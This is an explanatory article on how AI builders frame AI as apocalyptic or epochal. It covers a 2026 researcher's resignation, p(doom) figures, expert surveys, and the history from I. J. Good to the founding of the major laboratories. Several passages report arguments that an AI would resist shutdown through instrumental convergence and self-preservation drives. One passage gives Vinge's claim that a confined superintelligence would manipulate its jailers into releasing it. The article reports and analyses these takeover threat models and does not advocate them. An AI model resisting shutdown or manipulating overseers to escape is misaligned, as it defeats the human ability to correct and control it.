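# Apocalyptic and epochal framings of AI among the people who build it

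## What does it mean to describe AI in apocalyptic or epochal terms?

Many of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) describe it as a turning point in human history. Some expect AI to end most disease, some fear that it will kill everyone, and quite a few think both are possible. Researchers, a handful of companies and their critics discussed these views among themselves for years before the discussion reached the general public in September 2026.

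On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then four months at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. In a thread quoted in Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

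Coxon's complaint was narrower than the widely quoted phrase suggests. He called the safety work at both companies inadequate for the pressure it operates under, but not fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also objected to private companies taking such a decision alone. Gonzales (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits* that he said today's systems pose no immediate threat to civilisation and that he remains enthusiastic about what AI could do for medicine.

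Researchers had resigned with warnings like this before, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, observes that this time serving employees publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% "within the next decade" and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligent system safe and was not clearly on track to have one. He rated the risk from present models as low. A BBC report in Nairobi Law Monthly noted that he did not explain how a future system would attack humanity.

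Some of the coverage then got the date wrong. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opens with three Anthropic researchers warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". That matches Coxon, who gave a near date and no probability, but Hubinger gave a 10% probability over ten years. Combining the two claims gives a 10% chance of extinction by about 2030, which neither man asserted. If the 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4% would fall before the end of 2030, so moving all of it into the shorter period more than doubles the risk per year.

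### The vocabulary

Frontier laboratories are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what their makers or users intend. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety lead who backed Coxon, wrote that researchers have no reliable way to do this, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

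Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions vary, and some insiders avoid the term. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers "powerful AI", by which he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field.

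Hubinger worries that AI could reach superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) defines as an AI automatically improving its own capabilities. Models already write much of the code that goes into their successors. If each generation also does AI research better than the last, each new model could arrive sooner and bring a bigger gain. Researchers call this accelerating loop an intelligence explosion. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously.

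AI can help to build better AI without the gains compounding into an intelligence explosion. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects roughly this and calls it "lossy self-improvement". He thinks people and organisations will remain bottlenecks, and models that are superhuman at mathematics and software will stay weak at intuition and creativity.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, responded to the episode by warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". He added that most people could die. A world in which some people survive but never regain control would count as an existential catastrophe under the second half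 of this definition, though it would not make Hubinger's sentence true.

Insiders express these fears as p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. There are no past cases from which to derive the number. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has himself offered 10% to 20%, is quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* as saying that anyone giving such figures is "really just making a wild guess". People also use "doom" for different events, including literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation and the loss of human control over society. Amodei has given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", but this does not show that he is more pessimistic than Hubinger, whose figure covers only the death of everyone. Coxon told a reporter for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the word doom is "kind of silly".

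### Claims and framings

An apocalyptic framing describes AI as about to bring a final break in history, ending in ruin or salvation. An epochal framing is the weaker claim that AI is starting a new era, with changes at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. The two differ mainly in whether they leave room for repair. Industrialisation did enormous damage along with its benefits, and people spent the following century reducing that damage by passing factory laws and building sewers. People could respond to an epochal change from AI in a similar way. After a final break, either nobody would be left to make repairs or, in the hopeful version, little would need repairing.

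The word's history is another reason to include the hopeful version in the definition. "Apocalypse" comes from the Greek *apokalypsis*, meaning "unveiling". The Book of Revelation, which takes its name from that word, ends with a new heaven and a new earth. The word came to mean only catastrophe later, and anyone who uses it in that narrower sense will miss the hopeful predictions that people in the AI industry make.

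Speakers sometimes mix the two framings. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, closed a Google product event by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that he and his colleagues had debated the line beforehand. In the strong form of the singularity, which Amodei describes and rejects, the world is transformed instantly as intelligence builds on itself. The word "foothills" suggests a long climb instead, so Hassabis seems to have used an apocalyptic term for an epochal message.

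A second distinction, between a claim and its framing, matters more for judging these descriptions. A claim is a proposition with a probability and a date. Events can support it or count against it, and a forecaster who makes many claims builds up a track record. A framing is the story around the claim, including what kind of event this is, who plays which part, and how urgently everyone should act. It may be apt or misleading, but it has no probability. Showing that someone talks like a prophet therefore doesn't make their claim more or less likely, and a person can accept the claim without accepting the story.

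Hubinger's claim can be framed in religious or engineering terms. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, reads it as prophecy. He guesses that the laboratories pursue superintelligence because of a "futurist eschatology" (a doctrine of last things) in which a digital deity will either heal the world or destroy it. Hubinger's own wording is closer to a project review, with a hazard, an estimate, a missing plan and a doubtful schedule. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* extends the engineering comparison and asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing one-in-ten odds that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe.

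The same material also fits into ordinary policy work. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, hosts a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) is a machine-written entry in that monitor and has no official standing. Nolan pointed out that securities rules would require both companies to disclose their risks, "perhaps existential ones", to investors before going public. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei prefers the format of a briefing, asking what a national security adviser should worry about if a country of 50 million geniuses appeared in about 2027.

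Changing the framing can change the claim unnoticed, however, as happens in Newport's essay. He proposes that Hubinger is "really referring to" programs that repeatedly ask a language model what to do next, carry out the answer and update their record of the situation. Newport argues that such programs become hazardous when developers give them hacking tools, strip the model's safeguards, leave out checks on their actions and let them run for days without supervision. His remedy is to stop building that kind of system. This is a useful account of the hacking incidents of summer 2026, but it fails as a restatement of Hubinger's claim because it substitutes one that Newport accepts. Hubinger had said that his worry was superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which Newport does not believe such agents can reach on their own.

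The Boeing comparison keeps the number but has a different problem. Axios explains that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders take it to mean a failed safety test. The distinction has some merit, since a 10% that expresses ignorance should change much more with new evidence, in either direction, than a failure rate from thousands of flights. But someone deciding today whether to board should make much the same choice with either figure.

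### Three statements compared

Apocalyptic talk usually has four features: a final break with the past, a belief that the break will come soon, only two possible outcomes, both extreme, and a small group with a special role in deciding between them. Few statements have all four, and the combination is often unexpected.

Hubinger's post clearly has the first two features, since extinction is a final break and ten years is near. The third is missing, because he names only one extreme outcome, gives it a probability of at least 10%, and doesn't say how the rest divides between paradise, muddle and something in between. The fourth appears only faintly, in the "we" who have no plan. Coxon reports a stronger version, in which people at Anthropic believe nobody else will act responsibly "so they must do it themselves". That belief, which Hubinger does not state in his post, is part of why people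 who fear the technology keep building it.

The best-known earlier warning is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published on 30 May 2023, which calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. According to the preamble in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers kept the text short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks.

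The 2023 statement has only one of the four features, the final break. It contains no date, probability, promised land or chosen few. It is hardly a forecast, because someone who put the risk at 1% over two centuries could sign it alongside someone who expected the end by 2030, and no event could easily prove that either was wrong to sign. It compares the risk to dangers that governments already have treaties and agencies for. The drama came from the accompanying press release, which readers may be thinking of if they remember the statement as a prophecy. The release announced a "historic coalition" and quoted J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, on knowing that the world would not be the same.

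The third statement, a promise, is Amodei's prediction in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI will deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, enough to eliminate most cancer and to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease. He argues that roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives perhaps half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers tend to make these discoveries, often years later than they could have, which suggests to him that talent is scarce. Millions of tireless AI researchers might therefore raise the rate of discovery tenfold. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because experiments take time and some must wait for the results of others.

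Most of this is epochal, because Amodei measures progress against what human scientists would have achieved anyway, and hospitals, regulators and clinical trials still exist in the future he describes. He also explicitly rejects the fourth feature, criticizing AI company leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". In the later essay he says prophecies of doom are unhelpful for much the same reasons.

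He does not always follow that rule himself. The essay on cures raises the possibility that a lifespan of 150 years would give most people now alive enough time to live as long as they want, and an end to involuntary death from ageing would be a final break by most standards. The later essay calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage" for the species. It closes by imagining the same test on thousands of worlds, whose inhabitants either build a beautiful society or "succumb to slavery and destruction". Together, the two essays contain the break, the nearness and the pair of extreme outcomes. The sentence about extinction contains much less of this. Whether the tenfold speed-up is possible is a separate question that depends on how much of medicine's slowness comes from a shortage of ideas and how much from the time that cells, animals and patients take to respond.

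## How many AI researchers expect AI to transform or end civilisation?

Hubinger, Coxon and Amodei have all worked inside frontier laboratories, and their views may not be typical of people who study AI. Surveys of the wider field find calmer views. Most AI researchers think advanced AI will probably do more good than harm, yet more than half also put the chance that it will wipe out humanity, or do something about as bad, at 5% or higher.

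### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In October 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. It offered them about $50 to take part and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that feelings about extinction would not affect who answered. It received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

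Respondents had to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer was 10% for the best outcome and 5% for the worst. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave the worst outcome at least 5%. Each respondent also answered one question about extinction, chosen at random from three.

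| What the 2023 question asked about | Median answer | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 38% |
| AI causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 51% |
| AI causing extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

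A median of 5% means that at least half of the researchers gave a figure of 5% or more, not that one in twenty expects extinction. The mean probability for the "extremely bad" outcome was 9%, so at most 18% of respondents could have answered 50% or higher, and only if everyone else answered zero.

Answers to the question about control suggest that people are not firmly committed to these numbers. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI by any route, yet its median estimate was higher. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the two medians are inconsistent with each other. The forecasts of dates are even more inconsistent. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but did not give them the same chance of being able to take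 over every occupation until 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together.

Respondents considered the argument that an intelligence explosion could follow once AI does nearly all research, making technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave about an even chance that this argument is broadly correct. Respondents also gave a 20% chance of a dramatic acceleration within two years of human-level machines, and an 80% chance within thirty years. This forecast is closer to an epochal view than to an apocalyptic one.

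Opinions like these predate ChatGPT. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023, while the median for an extremely good one fell from 20% to 10%. Katja Grace, who leads the project, ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 she still described its results as "coming soon".

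In 2023, 85% of the invited researchers did not answer, so differences between those who did and those who didn't could have skewed the result. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace addresses the suspicion that worried people inflated it. Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to answer and more worried on average, so their lower response rate, if anything, reduced the figure. These checks make it unlikely that committed safety researchers produced the result, though they can't rule out that people who find the whole subject silly ignored the invitation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a different concern, that expert surveys may overrepresent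 researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

Grace concedes that the phrase "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" leaves it unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some write-in answers suggest that respondents had other disasters in mind.

Grace and colleagues summarise earlier surveys, whose results differ a good deal. Published machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019 gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome. In 2022, 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

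### Experts and the public in 2026

More recent numbers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. The institute surveys economists and industry and policy specialists as well as AI scientists. It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) measures transformation on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is comparable to agriculture, and level 10 to the rise of humans. In April and May 2026, experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 by 2040, a 24% chance of being at level 9 and an 11% chance of being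 at level 10. They therefore saw a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by then, and a 35% chance that it will matter at least as much as agriculture.

They are less sure when AGI will arrive. The institute defined it as commercially available AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 as the middle estimate of when they will agree, if they do. This is partly a forecast of other people's opinions, which had already caused confusion when *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that the question had asked how panel members would judge progress by then.

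The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June in which the panel estimated the risk of AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. If AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the risk at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work, the figures rise to 1%, 5% and 10%. Hubinger's estimate was much higher, at over 10% within a decade, and was for a worse outcome, the death of everyone. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, had found that most of the panel's forecasts "fall far short" of laboratory leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

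Experts seem to expect both more harm and more benefit from AI than the public does. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, while the median member of the public gave 35%. Yet 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, against 42% of the public.

Eight days after Coxon's resignation, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The result is hard to compare with a median of 5%, because someone who puts the odds of extinction at 5% could reasonably call that risk moderate or higher.

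CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Researchers may be moving the same way. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster. By November 2026, more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). The surveys asked different questions, so some of the apparent shift may come from the wording.

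### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' wide disagreement, which averages do not explain. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. The very few safety researchers came mostly from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey. Their average ratings are all exact multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that there were only seven of them.

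About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. Because these figures add up to 120%, at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a risk can deserve concern and still be exaggerated.

Field found that people who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that warnings of catastrophe are overblown. They would also like AGI sooner. People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

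Much of the disagreement is about whether people could always switch AI off. A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot achieve the goal afterwards. Safety researchers call this tendency of different goals to produce the same sub-goals instrumental convergence. The argument applies only if future AI has goals. Among Field's respondents, 35% thought that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, and 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge.

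The clusters group answers rather than people, so they don't show how many respondents belong to each camp. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25. A correlation of 0.25 is weak, with one answer accounting for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many respondents probably hold a mixture of beliefs from different camps.

Respondents who knew more about safety concepts also tended to be more concerned. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the name. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought humans can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

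That may be right, but the correlation would look the same if worry led people to read the arguments, or if people who found them weak soon stopped reading. Safety fellows know the vocabulary and probably chose the work because they were worried, so they would produce some of the correlation by themselves. A sceptic could also argue that concern comes from knowing less about practical machine learning, because the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about it.

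An experiment within the survey could have helped to separate these explanations. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts and asked for ratings of the same nine statements before and after. Three were warnings:

- an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell summarising fears about alignment
- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which deals mainly with other technologies
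- a vivid near-future scenario from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher

The fourth was a neutral WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, with no mention of AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but no text had a statistically significant effect. Participants rated Russell's excerpt most favourably. One respondent complained that a text offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

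Field takes the lack of change in opinion as support for the idea that experts hold settled worldviews, but the experiment was too small to show this. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so only a large shift in opinion would have been distinguishable from chance. Each text also took less than five minutes to read, which is a poor substitute for knowing a subject well.

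### Inside and outside the laboratories

For their later study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to long interviews and spoke to 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier laboratories, four used to work at one, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their usual reasons were that it would amplify every other danger and that institutions would not adapt in time.

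Sixteen interviewees also raised technical doubts about explosive growth, often citing limits on computing power or data. The sample had only 25 people, so at least eleven must have expressed both these doubts and worry about automated AI research. Researchers can therefore worry about such automation without being confident of an intelligence explosion.

The result of 20 out of 25 cannot be generalised to all AI researchers. The team found some participants by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and others at workshops on related topics. Ten came through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. People who have written about a danger, or whose colleagues have, are more likely to consider it serious, though the team did deliberately seek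 dissenters. Only one team member sorted the answers into themes, and no second reader checked the result.

The interviews are more useful for showing how people reason. Laboratory staff mostly saw a clear path from today's coding assistants to AI that does research by itself. Academics more often expected major obstacles, particularly in getting AI to come up with original ideas, though one professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing a doctoral student's work. A former laboratory researcher attributed the difference to laboratory staff having watched progress up close, as earlier arguments for limits "just turned out to be false". A doctoral student said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

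Participants also pointed out that believers leave universities for the laboratories, and that laboratories have to impress investors. Each group therefore has a social reason to hold the views it does. Laboratory staff also have direct evidence that most academics lack, and a handful of interviews cannot show how much of their view comes from that evidence and how much from where they work.

### What a p(doom) figure can mean

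Individual estimates vary even more than survey answers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists p(doom) figures from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who doubts the whole argument for doom, to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety. People are included in such lists because they said something quotable, so the lists are not representative samples of expert opinion. These people also define "doom" differently and make different assumptions about how AI will develop.

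The typical answer can change greatly depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that answered nearly the same question as the researchers in the AI Impacts survey. The audience's median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. The study's explanations for the difference include the audience having chosen to attend, a change in the question's wording, and more than two years of further AI progress.

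The format of the question can matter even more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which the median respondent put the odds of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when answering in percentages. When the question asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. The participants were lay people, and AI researchers, who work with probabilities, may answer more consistently. Still, the two medians differ by a factor of 750,000, which is a reason not to rely on the exact value of anyone's answer.

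There are no past cases to count, so even a carefully considered p(doom) expresses only a degree of confidence. Someone who gives 10% thinks catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten balls.

A single p(doom) figure also combines beliefs about how fast AI will progress with beliefs about how dangerous it would be. Suppose two people accept the forecasting panel's median estimates for 2100, a 2% risk after slow AI progress and 10% after rapid progress. If one is certain that progress will be slow and the other that it will be rapid, their p(doom) figures will differ fivefold, even though they agree on the risk from each pace of progress.

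## How did this outlook reach the AI laboratories, and how do newcomers take it up?

The idea that machines might soon surpass and displace people is older than the AI laboratories. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and eventually take control. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, starts the history with Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that a catastrophe of machine dominance was approaching. Over the next half-century, a few writers developed such remarks into a detailed argument. Several founders of the frontier laboratories read these writers, and many people who join the field today still do.

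### From Good to Bostrom

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the central step. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Much of alignment research is an attempt to meet that condition.

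Later writers tend to quote this passage alone, which hides how hopeful Good was. His paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He also tried to put a value on the machine, starting from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good thought the machine might reasonably be valued at a million times that, "although the sign is uncertain". It could give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it could make humanity redundant. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that by 1998 Good had come to suspect that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines.

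Good's argument shows that a machine could improve on its own design, but not that the improvements would stay large, so it does not establish that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, as he wrote. Suppose each gain makes possible a further gain *r* times its size. If *r* is 0.5, the gains add up to twice the first one, and if *r* is 0.9, they add up to ten times the first. For the total to grow until some outside limit stops it, *r* must stay at 1 or above. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who did much to popularise the fear of superintelligence, starts from Good's paragraph but treats the returns on reinvesting such gains as an open problem.

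Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, added a date and a reason why nobody could stop the process. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that superhuman intelligence would be possible within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He based the date largely on steady improvement in computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He complained that Good had not pursued the "most disturbing consequences" of his argument, since an ultraintelligent machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

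Vinge then argued against the obvious precautions. Confinement would fail because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than its jailers would eventually find some "helpful advice" that incidentally led to its release. Strict built-in rules would make a machine less capable, and competitors would prefer the unrestricted version. Competition would also defeat bans, because automation brings such large economic and military advantages that any country that gave it up would merely let someone else get there first. Vinge offered little evidence for this last claim, which is about politics, but it may have influenced the laboratories more than anything he wrote about machines. He was less sure that superhuman intelligence was possible, and described a world in which hardware progress stalls and nothing ever "wakes up".

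The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the same expectation its most popular and cheerful form. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he extrapolated the exponential growth of computing power and predicted that AI would reach human level by 2029 and that people would have merged with far more intelligent machines by 2045.

Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast too. As a teenager he posted *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), which presented superhuman intelligence as the way to end death, disease and hunger, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to help build it. At first he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. He later decided that a mind could be extremely intelligent and still pursue almost any goal, and in autobiographical posts from 2008 he described his early plans as a mistake that could have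 killed everyone. The Singularity Institute came to see the danger as "indifference, not malice", since humans need scarce resources to survive and a machine with other goals might use them for something else. The institute also declined to predict whether things would go well or badly, because trying to intervene would be pointless if the outcome were predetermined.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, turned this material into an academic book. *Superintelligence* (2014) separates intelligence from goals, as Yudkowsky had, and argues from instrumental convergence that a machine with almost any goal would try to acquire resources. His best-known example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which uses up everything, including people, to make more. The book discusses Good's proviso over several hundred pages, and it reached people who would not have read internet forums.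 One was Elon Musk, who recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

### Founding the laboratories

DeepMind had the most direct connection to these writers. Shane Legg, who founded it in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, has said he came to expect human-level AI by the late 2020s after reading Kurzweil in about 2001. His doctoral thesis was called *Machine Super Intelligence*, and in a 2011 interview on LessWrong he named AI as his "number 1 risk for this century". Legg and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute. Hassabis had also come to AI through chess, video games and neuroscience.

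OpenAI has the best documentary record, because Musk later sued his co-founders and their emails came before a court. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's book. On 25 May he wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduce his answer, "almost definitely not", and his inference that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". This is Vinge's argument about competition, with the addition that the right people should hurry, since someone will build the machine anyway.

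In the same email, Altman said he hoped to recruit many of the top fifty or so researchers, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. He proposed that a non-profit hold the technology on behalf of the world and that staff receive "startup-like compensation". Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation". According to The Decoder, Altman's next outline proposed a small elite team under five governors, including himself and Musk, and Musk agreed to all of it. Altman gave the mission as "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", as reproduced in The Tech Emails Files.

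Fear of a rival was part of OpenAI's plan from the start. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* quotes Musk as writing that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". The article also credits him with the phrase "AGI dictatorship", but in The Tech Emails Files the phrase appears in a 2017 email to Musk from Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, writing for himself and Greg Brockman. They shared Musk's fear, but they were objecting to the power he wanted over OpenAI, a worry that The Verge also found in the trial exhibits. Within two years, OpenAI's founders were using the argument they had made against Google against each other.

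Private emails are better evidence of motive than later speeches, but these emails were also pitches. Altman was writing to Musk, a very rich man who already feared AI, and later asked him for $20 million a year for three years. He had reason to stress the danger of leaving AGI to Google. But he probably didn't invent the concern for the occasion, since he had published his blog post on extinction three months earlier.

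No comparable set of founding emails exists for Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff started in 2021, but its intellectual origins are fairly clear. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, traces alignment as a research agenda from Bostrom to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. That paper restated the worry as ordinary machine-learning problems, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become concerned about AI after reading Yudkowsky, led Anthropic's first large funding round. The company's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) takes an epochal view, by the definitions used here. In it, the company explained that its founders thought AI's impact might be "comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions" and were not confident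 that it would go well.

Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind to get funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai", though Yudkowsky had spent those years warning that AGI projects could kill everyone.

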